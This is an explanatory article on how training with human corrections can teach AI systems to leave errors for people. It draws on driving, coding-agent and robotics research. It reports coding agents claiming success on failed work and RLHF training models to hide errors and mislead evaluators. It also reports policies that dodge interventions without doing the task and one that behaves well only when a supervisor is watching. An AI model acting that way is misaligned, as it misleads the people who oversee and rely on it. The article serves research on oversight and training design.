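# AI systems that learn to rely on humans compensating for their mistakes

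## What does it mean for an AI system to rely on people to fix its mistakes?

AI systems that drive cars, write software or control robots make mistakes, and the people who work with them correct many of these. Companies often train the next version of a system on records of this work, hoping to make such corrections unnecessary. But if the records include a job's success and leave out what a person did to save it, the next version may take less care in situations where somebody usually steps in.

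In an example from *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a car driving itself under supervision in a Chinese city left too little room for a sanitation worker entering its path. The driver took the wheel and swung left. The car saved data from thirty seconds before the driver's move to thirty seconds after it, and the researchers used thousands of such recordings to retrain the driving model.

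Programmers also correct AI systems' mistakes. In one episode from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a developer wanted pagination, meaning separate pages to click through. The coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, instead built a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, and the developer had to object. Other programmers rewrite the code themselves instead of asking the agent to fix it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) can identify these rewrites because its data show whether a human or a machine wrote each line of the finished code.

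In American warehouses, robots from the company Ultra pack online orders while a remote team stands by. When the model controlling a robot makes a mistake, someone intervenes so that the order still goes out correctly, and the episode becomes data for the next model, according to the model's developer, Physical Intelligence (2026). The simplest form of help is an emergency stop. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a person who presses the button marks the robot's behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what it should have done instead.

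A correction is anything a person does to stop, undo or repair an AI system's error. An override is a correction in which a supervisor replaces the system's chosen action before it takes effect. A takeover is a correction in which a driver or operator temporarily takes control of a vehicle or robot. An override can make the executed action (what happens) differ from the intended action (what the system chose). If a robot arm starts to reach for a glass and a supervisor stops the arm, the intended action is the reach and the executed action is standing still. A training record may include either action or both.

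People also step in when nothing is wrong. Ren and colleagues warn that drivers sometimes take over from a reasonable plan, and many drivers switch the system off because they want to turn or change lanes. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) started with 16,446 clips of drivers taking control and, after reviewing the video, kept 6,206 in which the car was only holding its lane or following traffic. An intervention in a log is therefore an imperfect sign that the system made an error.

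### How these systems learn

Each of these systems chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a trained neural network. The policy in Ren's cars takes in seven camera views and laser scans, plans a path six seconds ahead, and makes a new plan ten times a second. A coding agent's policy takes in the conversation so far and produces the next piece of text or the next command.

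In imitation learning, engineers record people doing a task and train a policy to act similarly in similar situations. According to Ren and colleagues, most driving models that use a single network to go from sensor data to a planned path begin this way. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains a known weakness of the method in robots. A robot that misses a grasp ends up in a situation slightly different from any in its demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and the small errors compound. One remedy is to let the robot run, have an expert take over when it goes wrong, and add the expert's recovery to the training data. The robot can then learn how to recover from its own mistakes, which the original demonstrations could not teach it.

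Reinforcement learning starts from trial and error. The policy acts, engineers' software scores the results with a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where π is the policy, Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The hard part is working out which action deserves the credit or the blame. Physical Intelligence gives the case of a robot that struggles to fit the handled filter into an espresso machine because it had picked the filter up at a bad angle some time earlier. Many algorithms deal with this by training a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a situation or an action. If the estimate drops after the bad grasp, the algorithm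 can mark the grasp down even though the failure came later.

Products in daily use apply the same idea when they learn from user feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. The measures they track include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.

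All these methods use only recorded data. A driver's fright or a developer's lost half hour therefore affects the policy only if engineers measure it and subtract it from the reward, or if it leaves some other trace in the data.

### Who is supposed to be watching

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard for cars, specifies who must supervise at each of six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A Level 0 car gives at most warnings and momentary help. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both at once. A Level 3 car does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

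Drivers must supervise the car at levels up to and including Level 2. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the levels, says these drivers "must constantly supervise". *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, says "You drive, you monitor", and NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention. A Level 2 car may give no signal that it needs help, so drivers must also notice problems themselves. Wang and Zhou note that drivers can take over without any request, when the car stops responding as they think it should.

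The standard assigns these roles according to how the makers designed the system, regardless of what people do in practice. SAE says a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Coding agents and warehouse robots have no equally recognized scale, and their makers divide the work through contracts, instructions and habit.

### Four reasons why an error reaches a person

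Any of four histories could have led to the near miss with the sanitation worker, and the data from the minute around the takeover would look much the same in each case.

The car may have been unable to do better. For instance, some driver-assistance systems cannot stop for a red light or a stop sign, so the driver has to make every such stop. The remedy is a better sensor, a larger network or more varied data, because more caution within the policy's existing abilities would not help.

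The policy may instead have been able to handle the case but misjudged it, giving a high probability to a wrong prediction, such as that the worker would stay at the kerb. This is loosely described as the system believing it is right. The developer who asked for pagination encountered this kind of error when the agent filled a gap in the request with a plausible guess. Tang and colleagues also found agents reporting success on work that had not succeeded. Some of those reports may be miscalculations, where nothing in the agent's processing marked the work as doubtful, but a session log records only what the agent did, so it cannot show how training produced the habit.

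A third possibility is designed reliance, in which the system's makers openly assign a person the job of correcting its mistakes from the start. Standard examples are a Level 2 car and a coding tool whose maker tells users to review every change before accepting it. This arrangement can be good or bad, depending on whether the person can do the job, but in either case the person knows about it or could have known.

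Finally, training with corrections may have made the policy less careful than it would otherwise be. Suppose earlier versions of the car often passed close to pedestrians, drivers always steered away in time, and the training data recorded a quick trip with no collision. A policy trained on that data could learn to leave pedestrians less room. Only this fourth history is learned reliance, and Ren and colleagues give no reason to think it explains their case.

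A system can rely on people for more than one of these reasons at once. A Level 2 car relies on its driver by design, but training might also shift its policy so that the driver has to do more than the makers planned. The driver's formal responsibility would stay the same, which is one reason it does not settle whether the system has learned to rely on drivers.

### The test that defines learned reliance

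Learned reliance is a change in an AI system's policy, caused by corrections during training, that makes it commit or risk more errors than it would have without those corrections. The definition compares two policies trained with the same network, algorithm, task and amount of experience, though the second training run may never have taken place. In the first run, people correct the system and it receives no penalty for needing their help. In the second, either no one corrects it or it is penalized for needing correction. If the second policy acts more carefully, the first had learned to rely on people.

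Suppose a coding agent hands over code without running the tests in 30 of every 100 tasks, while an otherwise identical agent, whose reward falls with every minute users spend on repairs, does so in 10. The difference of 20 is learned reliance, and the remaining 10 need some other explanation. If both agents skipped the tests in 30 tasks, reliance on users' corrections would not explain the skipping.

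The choice of comparison matters because corrections teach the learner as well as protect it. Roboticists normally expect a policy to depend less on people as it improves through training, and *ARMADA* (2025), a paper on several robots sharing human help, states that it should. A learner trained without corrections may be clumsier because it has been taught less, which could hide any carelessness that corrections cause. It may also have accidents that nobody would allow outside a simulator. Keeping the corrections but lowering the reward from R to R − c for each one avoids both problems. Here c is the burden on the person, and the drawback is that someone has to put a figure on it.

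The relevant comparison is between errors in the system's intended actions. A falling number of corrections proves little, because it can also fall when supervisors stop paying attention or when the policy avoids their objections without doing the job. For example, in a simulation by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor of a landing craft intervenes only when it descends too fast near the ground, so the craft can avoid every intervention by staying in the air.

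Some learned reliance may be harmless or even worthwhile. If a packing robot works much faster because an operator occasionally nudges a box into place, the warehouse may gain hours while the operator loses a few seconds. Offloading is the narrower and worse case in which learned reliance places more burden or risk on people than the system saves. An agent that skips a test to save ten seconds and leaves its user with an afternoon of debugging would be offloading, provided that training with corrections had produced the habit.

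A system can learn to rely on people to fix its mistakes without intending to, or even containing a representation of the supervisor. Corrections change which actions and outcomes end up in the training data, and different data produce a different policy. The worry predates today's language-model agents. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that would learn neither to prevent nor to seek human interruptions. Langlois and Everitt restated the worry in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), using the example of a car. A supervisor keeps the car from driving off the road during training but will be absent later, so the car's policy should not learn to rely on being rescued.

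### When people rely on the machine

The reverse problem, that people rely too much on machines, is better known. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, review the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. They also imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention drifts. A related term, automation complacency, means that people monitor a machine less when it usually works.

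Those are changes in people, and they can happen even if the machine's software never changes. Learned reliance is a change in the AI system's policy. It can develop while every supervisor stays alert, and alert supervisors may even make it more likely because their corrections lead to good outcomes despite the system's errors.

People's reliance on a system and the system's reliance on people can make each other worse. When a system rarely fails visibly, people have little reason to keep checking its work, so they catch fewer errors. If the system has also learned to leave more errors for them to fix, more will get through. The errors they miss may then be treated as acceptable work in the next round of training. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept a larger share of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the finished code, but the researchers could not tell whether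 the code was better or users were checking it less closely. A company that rewards its model for code that users keep can't tell either, and would be rewarding the model for users' inattention as well as for the quality of its code.

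## How could training teach a policy to count on being rescued?

Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores best in the records. People's corrections can make careless work score best, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

### A worked example

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 and a policy can do it carefully or quickly. Careful work subtracts 2, perhaps for computing time, and contains an error 1% of the time. Quick work subtracts nothing and contains an error 10% of the time. An uncaught error subtracts 100. People catch 95% of errors and repair the work so that it still counts as finished. They lose time worth 30 on each catch, and no log records this loss.

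Over 1,000 tasks, quick work produces 100 errors, of which people catch 95 and miss 5. The misses reduce the total recorded reward by 500, or 0.50 per task, so it averages 9.50 per task. Careful work produces 10 errors per 1,000 tasks, and people miss one error in every 2,000 tasks. Its recorded reward averages 10 − 2 − 0.05 = 7.95 per task. An algorithm that maximises recorded reward will therefore settle on quick work.

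The people doing the repairs would rank the two differently. Their 95 catches cost them 2,850, or 2.85 per task, compared with 0.285 per task for careful work. Careful work scores higher once those costs are subtracted, and its lead is much larger if nobody is checking, because every error then does its full damage.

| Average value per task | Quick work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward, with people catching 95% of errors | 9.50 | 7.95 |
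| The same, minus what the catches cost people | 6.65 | 7.665 |
| Nobody checking | 0 | 7 |

This fits the definition of learned reliance. The policy learns to work quickly only when humans correct its mistakes and training doesn't penalize it for the corrections. It would learn to work carefully if it were trained without corrections, or if the penalty for each one fully reflected the human effort involved.

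### The general condition

Let k be the effort that quick work saves, d the difference between the two error rates, q the catch rate, H the harm from an uncaught error and c the cost of a catch to people. Switching from careful to quick work gains k in recorded reward and loses the harm from the additional errors that slip through. Recorded reward therefore favours quick work when

k > d × (1 − q) × H.

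The true comparison also counts the additional errors that people have to catch, so quick work is really better only when

k > d × [(1 − q) × H + q × c].

In the example, the first threshold is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 and the second is 0.09 × (5 + 28.5) = 3.015. Offloading occurs exactly when the effort saved lies between the two, and here it is 2. If quick work saved less than 0.45, careful work would earn more even under the recorded reward. If it saved more than 3.015, quick work would be better for everyone combined, though the people doing the repairs might still object.

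Making repairs less burdensome can have the same effect. If people lost 10 instead of 30 on each catch, quick work would be worth 8.55 and careful work 7.855 with everything counted. The policy would still rely on its supervisors, but that reliance would be worthwhile. Quick and careful work would be worth the same if people lost about 18 per catch.

Quick and careful work earn the same recorded reward when 2 = 0.09 × (1 − q) × 100, which gives a catch rate q of 7/9, or about 78%. Below that rate, enough errors slip through and do recorded harm that careful work scores higher. At a catch rate of 70%, for example, careful work scores 7.70 and quick work 7.00. Better supervision therefore protects people from the current policy's errors but reduces the incentive for the next policy to avoid them.

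The calculation assumes that the log records all the harm from missed errors, that the catch rate doesn't depend on what the policy does, and that the algorithm compares average rewards correctly. Real training can violate all of these assumptions, and there are at least four ways it may teach a policy to leave errors to people.

### Imitating records that people repaired

Imitation learning has no reward to maximise, but it can still teach a policy to repeat mistakes that people had to fix. The record of a rescued job contains the policy's mistake followed by a person's repair, and if engineers use the whole sequence as an example of good work, the learner copies the mistake too. Ren and colleagues warn that in driving logs, a path recorded from just before a person takes over combines the car's own driving with a correction that may have come late, so imitating it can teach late reactions.

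Engineers might try to avoid this by keeping only the records of jobs that ended well, but corrections weaken that filter. Suppose the records are split evenly between quick and careful work, with the error rates from the example. Discarding the failures would reduce quick work to 47.6% of the remaining records if nobody corrected errors, but only to 49.9% if people corrected 95% of them. If a policy then copied the remaining mixture and produced new records to be filtered the same way, quick work would fall to about 28% after ten rounds without corrections, but only to 49% with them. The corrections keep the filter from removing much of the carelessness already in the records, though nothing in this process pushes the policy towards more of it.

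Some methods go beyond copying and try to reproduce the best results in the records. One of them, Decision Transformer, trains a network on logged sequences of situations, actions and rewards. Engineers then request a high total reward, and the network produces the action most likely to lead to it. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a choice between two actions to show what can go wrong. One action leads to a reward of 10 or −10, and the other to 6 or 4, each with equal probability. The second action is better on average, with a mean reward of 5 rather than 0, but a network asked for a reward of 10 will choose the first because only that action ever produced a 10.

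Villaflor and colleagues were concerned with traffic, where such a policy drives as though other road users will make room for it. A dependable rescuer could have the same effect, because the log records the good outcome with the action that came before the rescue. The fault can also arise without a rescuer. In the worked example, only quick work ever earns a full 10, so a policy asked for 10 would work quickly even if nobody had ever checked its work. That recklessness would come from the method itself, and it counts as learned reliance only to the extent that corrections make it worse.

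### Values that flow back past a rescue

Algorithms that train a value function usually pass credit back to earlier actions one step at a time. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the value of the last action towards

rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁),

where rₜ is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) is the estimated value of the next action in the next situation. Over many updates, a reward at the end of a job raises the estimates for earlier and earlier actions. If a person took control between a mistake and the final success, the credit can pass through the person's actions and reach the mistake.

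*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot job that a human rescued into normal work, a stretch of poor actions and the human's recovery. Existing methods apply the same update to all three parts, so the poor actions earn credit for a success they nearly prevented. Liu and colleagues found inflated values for such actions in all five robot tasks they studied.

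Their discount factor of 0.98 allows a rough calculation, with success worth 1 and every other step worth 0. If a robot grasps an object badly, but a person rescues the job and it succeeds 20 steps after the grasp, the bad grasp receives credit of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Without the rescue, it would have received 0. A clean grasp that leads to success in 10 steps receives 0.82, so the robot should still learn to prefer that. But a slow, careful approach that takes 25 steps receives only 0.60, less than the rescued mistake. Because discounting favours faster success, it can turn the mistake's inflated value into a preference for the careless action, even when engineers never meant to penalise care.

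Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReF-HIL* that when a human recovers from a robot's mistakes and the task succeeds, that success can raise the estimated values of those mistakes. To counter this, their algorithm pushes the values of up to ten of the robot's actions immediately before each intervention below that of a reference action learned from successful human control.

The danger is greater if engineers reward the intervention itself. *Q-OIL* (2026) adds a bonus when people intervene, to encourage a robot to explore the kinds of action they demonstrate. With a single value function, the bonus would spread to earlier steps and reinforce whatever had triggered the intervention. The method therefore trains two value functions. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, but it estimates future rewards using the other, which includes only the task reward, so the bonus stays at the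 step where the person intervened.

Records of human recoveries can also make values more accurate. In *ROVE* (2026), a robot wipes handwriting off a board. A value function trained without human examples overvalued a half-wiped board. One trained with them gave the unfinished work a lower value and tracked actual progress more closely, though the comparison used a single held-out recording. The human examples included recoveries from near-failures, which the robot's own attempts rarely contained. Adding human data therefore doesn't necessarily inflate values. The choice of algorithm also matters. Langlois and Everitt prove that some learning rules ignore overrides.

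### The same mistake in a hospital

A value estimate describes what happens when everyone involved behaves as they did in the data. This caused a problem for researchers in the mid-1990s who were trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one system in the project learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

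Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. If a hospital had sent them home because of the prediction, they would have lost the care that made the prediction accurate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77, but the team still chose it for use with patients. They knew how to correct a network's error about asthma, but they could not see what similar errors it contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

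Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients to train a model that shows each factor's effect as a separate graph. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as less likely to die. The researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a graph, but the driving network in Ren's study has about 140 million parameters and no equivalent graphs.

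The pneumonia model is only a partial parallel to learned reliance. It made predictions but took no actions, nobody was correcting its mistakes, and it had nothing to gain from carelessness. The case does show how a good outcome can hide the human effort behind it. Learned reliance also requires a policy to choose its actions using the resulting misleading estimate.

### Rewards for work that people accept

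Often, a missed error never appears in the log as the loss of 100 that the worked example assumed. If the reward depends on people accepting the work, as in Cursor's production training, an error that nobody notices counts as a success.

The effect of the catch rate depends on how training treats missed errors. Suppose a company subtracts 30 from the policy's reward for every error that people catch and nothing for the errors they miss. If people catch a fraction q of errors, quick work earns 10 − 3q on average and careful work earns 8 − 0.3q, so quick work earns more whenever the catch rate is below about 74%. Inattentive supervisors therefore weaken the incentive to take care when missed errors pass as successes, whereas attentive supervisors weaken it when missed errors show up as losses.

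In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. In their simplest example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A person compares two failed installations and prefers the one with no visible error because it looks clean. Training on such choices teaches the assistant to hide errors.

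To state this generally, let G(s) be the true total reward for a sequence of events s. The evaluator sees only part of what happened, o(s), and forms a belief about the rest. Training then maximises the average of

G_obs(s) = E[G(s′) | o(s)],

where the expectation runs over the sequences s′ that the evaluator considers possible. In other words, the policy learns to produce work that looks good to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is worse than the best possible one, it must do at least one of two things. It may lead people to overestimate its work more than the best policy would, or it may spend effort on making a good impression. The proof assumes that what people see follows from events without any randomness. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its likely behaviour, which the researchers call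 unrealistic.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF made models more convincing without making them better at their tasks. People judging whether a model's programs were correct were wrong 31.3% of the time before RLHF and 45.7% of the time after it. When people judged answers to questions, RLHF with a task-specific reward raised their error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often when their output was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

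A policy that learns to keep its defects from being noticed is also relying on human repair if people later find and fix those defects and no record of this reaches the training data. For example, a developer might spend a day tracing a fault in code that a colleague accepted a month earlier, and the original reward didn't account for that day of work.

### Scores that charge nothing for a confident wrong answer

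A language model can leave errors for people to correct even if nobody corrected it during training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some of a model's mistakes begin in pretraining, when it learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors come from a lack of information and have nothing to do with anyone correcting the model.

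Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average, which is better than abstaining however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of automated tests.

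They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain.

A confident mistake is worse for the user than an admission of ignorance. After an "I don't know", the user knows what to look up, but a plausible wrong date gives them no reason to check. The usual score gives both a zero, so it leaves out the work of finding the mistake, much as the log in the worked example leaves out the work of catching one. Guessing that arises this way is not learned reliance in the strict sense, because corrections did not cause it. It becomes learned reliance if wrong answers carry no penalty because people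 repair them later.

Scoring is only one explanation for these mistakes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses it alongside a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. It also notes that larger models are reasonably good at estimating how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Better scoring can help only where a model has some usable signal of how likely it is to be right.

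### When none of these routes operates

The two thresholds in the worked example differ by d × q × c, the extra repair cost that quick work imposes on people. This gap disappears if repairs cost nothing, if people catch no errors, or if quick and careful work are equally reliable. It also disappears if engineers subtract the full cost of each catch from the reward. Recorded reward and true cost then favour the same way of working, as long as the log also includes the harm from missed errors.

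Careful work must also take more effort than quick work, and that effort must lower the policy's reward. Otherwise, careful work earns more recorded reward at any catch rate below 100%. A discount factor or a time limit can penalise effort even when the reward includes no explicit penalty for it. The policy must also try quick work during training, since reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

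Imitation avoids the problem if engineers remove the mistakes that came before people's repairs from the training data, or replace them with better actions. In value learning, a mistake must not get credit for the rescue it made necessary. Rewards based on acceptance are harder to fix, because they have to reflect whether the work was correct, including defects found only after a user has approved it. Tests have to score a wrong answer below an honest "I don't know".

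A policy that no longer changes cannot learn to rely on anyone, although it may keep a habit from earlier training. If it starts to need more help, the cause is something other than new learning, perhaps harder tasks or supervisors who step in sooner.

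## Does the learning algorithm decide whether a policy leans on its supervisor?

Two learning algorithms can learn opposite things from the same overrides. One may learn that drifting wide on a bend is nearly harmless because a driver usually prevents the crash, while the other learns the full penalty for the crash. Langlois and Everitt worked out which algorithms learn which, using a small extension of the standard model of reinforcement learning.

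### Putting the supervisor into the model

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R and the discount factor γ. It takes for granted that whatever the policy chooses actually happens. Langlois and Everitt's Modified-Action Markov Decision Process (MAMDP) drops that assumption by adding one item:

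(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ).

The new item is the action-selection function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the system's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a, and the model is an ordinary MDP. If a driver always steers when the car would drift, the probability of steering then is 1, whatever the policy chooses. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act. It also covers worn motors and random exploration, which make the executed action differ from the intended one.

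Suppose a car has to choose between two lanes. The wide lane gives a reward of 5 and ends the trip. The narrow lane gives a reward of 8 and leads to a bend, where steering has no penalty and drifting has a penalty of 20. With no discounting, a car that takes the narrow lane on its own gets a total of 8 if it steers and −12 if it drifts. A car that drifts half the time averages −2, so it would do better in the wide lane.

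If we add a driver who replaces every drift with steering, the car earns 8 in the narrow lane however badly its policy handles the bend. If the driver catches only 95% of drifts, the average penalty for an intended drift falls from 20 to 1.

### Four objectives

Reward maximisation means finding the policy with the highest total reward in the world as it is, including the supervisor. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms do this by trying many policies and comparing their total rewards, ignoring what happened at each step. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the MAMDP, with the overrides in force.

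A reward maximiser is therefore indifferent between steering and drifting when a perfect driver supervises it. With the 95% driver, it prefers steering by only 1 point, so it would skip any precaution against drifting that reduced its reward by more than that, just as quick work won in the earlier example. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well only when a supervisor was simulating it.

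Q-learning has a different objective, called Bellman optimality. Its update moves each value estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state. In other words, it assumes that the best next action will follow. P_A doesn't appear in this rule, and the second proposition shows that its solutions are exactly the optimal policies and values of the MDP without overrides.

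At the bend, Q-learning records each executed action with its reward. It records a successful rescue as steering, with a reward of 0. If the car drifts on 500 of 1,000 passes and the driver stops 475 of those drifts, Q-learning records only the other 25 as drifting, each with the full penalty of 20. Because it keeps a separate estimate for each action, having few recorded drifts slows learning but does not reduce the penalty it learns for drifting.

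The other two objectives use the value of the current policy instead of the value of the best possible next action. The classic algorithm of this kind is Sarsa, whose update uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum over actions. Overrides make "the next action" ambiguous, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, even if a different action was executed, while Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action.

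The third proposition shows that the virtual version's objective has the same solutions as the MDP without overrides. The fourth shows that the empirical version estimates the policy's value with the supervisor still in place. The empirical version accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the present one, where it compares executed actions as if the policy could freely choose among them. Empirical Sarsa would therefore learn to steer at the bend, but it would value the lane leading there as though the driver will still intervene. Its objective may also have no solution, in which case Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof does not apply.

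The table shows each method's result for the example while the car still drifts half the time and the driver catches 95% of drifts. The wide lane is worth 5 in every case.

| Method | Value of the narrow lane | Penalty for drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 7.5 | 1 |
| Q-learning | 8 | 20 |
| Virtual Sarsa | −2 | 20 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 7.5 | 20 |

Only Virtual Sarsa would keep this clumsy car in the wide lane. As the policy learns to steer, Virtual Sarsa's value for the narrow lane rises to 8, the same as Q-learning's.

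### When the rescuer never fails

Q-learning updates its estimate for drifting only when the driver fails to stop a drift. If the driver stops every drift, the estimate stays at its initial value. An initial value of 0 leaves drifting tied with steering, and a higher one makes Q-learning rate drifting above steering permanently. Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem doesn't apply in this case, because it requires the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often.

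Even an imperfect driver can make the car learn very slowly. Langlois and Everitt's Q-learner acts at random on 10% of steps. A car that had learned to steer but still acted at random this often would try to drift on one pass in 20, and the driver would fail to stop a drift only once in every 400 passes.

The theorem also assumes that the policy could itself choose any action in the log. A real car may be unable to copy a driver's swerve because only the driver saw the pedestrian. Q-learning would then overvalue both the moment before the swerve and the mistake that led to it. This is one possible cause of the inflated values that Liu and colleagues measured in robots.

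In their work on interruptions, Orseau and Armstrong had already encountered the problem of too little experience. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching one from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors. The interruption reduces the robot's reward, whereas the driver's rescue saves the car from a penalty, but both interventions distort what the system learns about its task.

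They call a learner safely interruptible if, after enough training with interruptions, it acts optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. During training the system follows the mixture

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, π_INT is the behaviour that the interruption imposes, and θ is the probability that the system obeys. Orseau and Armstrong keep θ below 1 and let it rise towards 1 over time, so that the system still gets enough experience of every action. They prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the system would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. With a smaller c, it would ignore fewer interruptions but have fewer chances to learn what its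 own actions lead to.

Under these conditions, they prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Like Virtual Sarsa, their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, updates using a next action drawn from the policy instead of the one executed. They leave open whether the same can be done for policy search methods, which adjust the policy directly.

### Why on-policy versus off-policy is the wrong test

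An on-policy algorithm learns about the policy that produces its data, while an off-policy algorithm can learn about a different one. This difference seemed to explain the results, since Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) relied on the distinction in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, when they tested learning algorithms in small grid-based worlds.

The objective that an algorithm satisfies in the long run predicts its response to overrides better than the label "on-policy" or "off-policy" does. Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but each has a different objective. Langlois and Everitt prove that Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

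The label "off-policy" can also be misleading in practice. Rainbow, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, usually adds up the rewards from several real steps before using its value estimate, which makes it partly on-policy. When Leike and colleagues let it add up three steps, it quickly adapted to a change in its own behaviour that one-step Q-learning ignores, so they used one step in their experiments. A car that learned from three-step totals would include the driver's rescue when valuing the narrow lane.

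### Which action goes into the log

Q-learning ignores the rescuer only if the log contains the executed action. If engineers record the intended action instead, drifts in the log are followed by a penalty of 0 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest. Q-learning then estimates the average penalty for drifting at 1, as a reward maximiser would. If the driver caught every drift, Q-learning would value drifting and steering equally.

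Leike and colleagues encountered this in their own code. In one of their worlds, an interruption forced the agent to move up when its policy proposed left. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions only when the update used "up" instead of "left", which required a small change to the program.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of software that blocks unsafe actions, lists four ways to record an altered action. Engineers can log

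- the intended action with the reward that followed,
- the intended action with a penalty for having needed the change,
- the executed action with its reward, or
- both of the last two.

The survey suggests that logging the executed action may suit off-policy learning better than on-policy learning, because on-policy algorithms are designed to learn from their own choices. For on-policy algorithms, it favours logging the intended action. Without a penalty, that log hides the harm a drift would have caused if the supervisor had not stepped in. The survey compares 17 general-purpose methods that replace or adjust actions. Five log the intended action without a penalty, six add a penalty, and only two log the executed action. The other four use special algorithms, filter actions only after training, or have no entry.

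Some robot systems that learn from people do log the action that was executed. *BEE* (2026), which trains robots controlled by large vision-language-action models, records the person's correction as the action. It stores every step, whether the robot or the person was in control, in the memory from which an off-policy value function learns.

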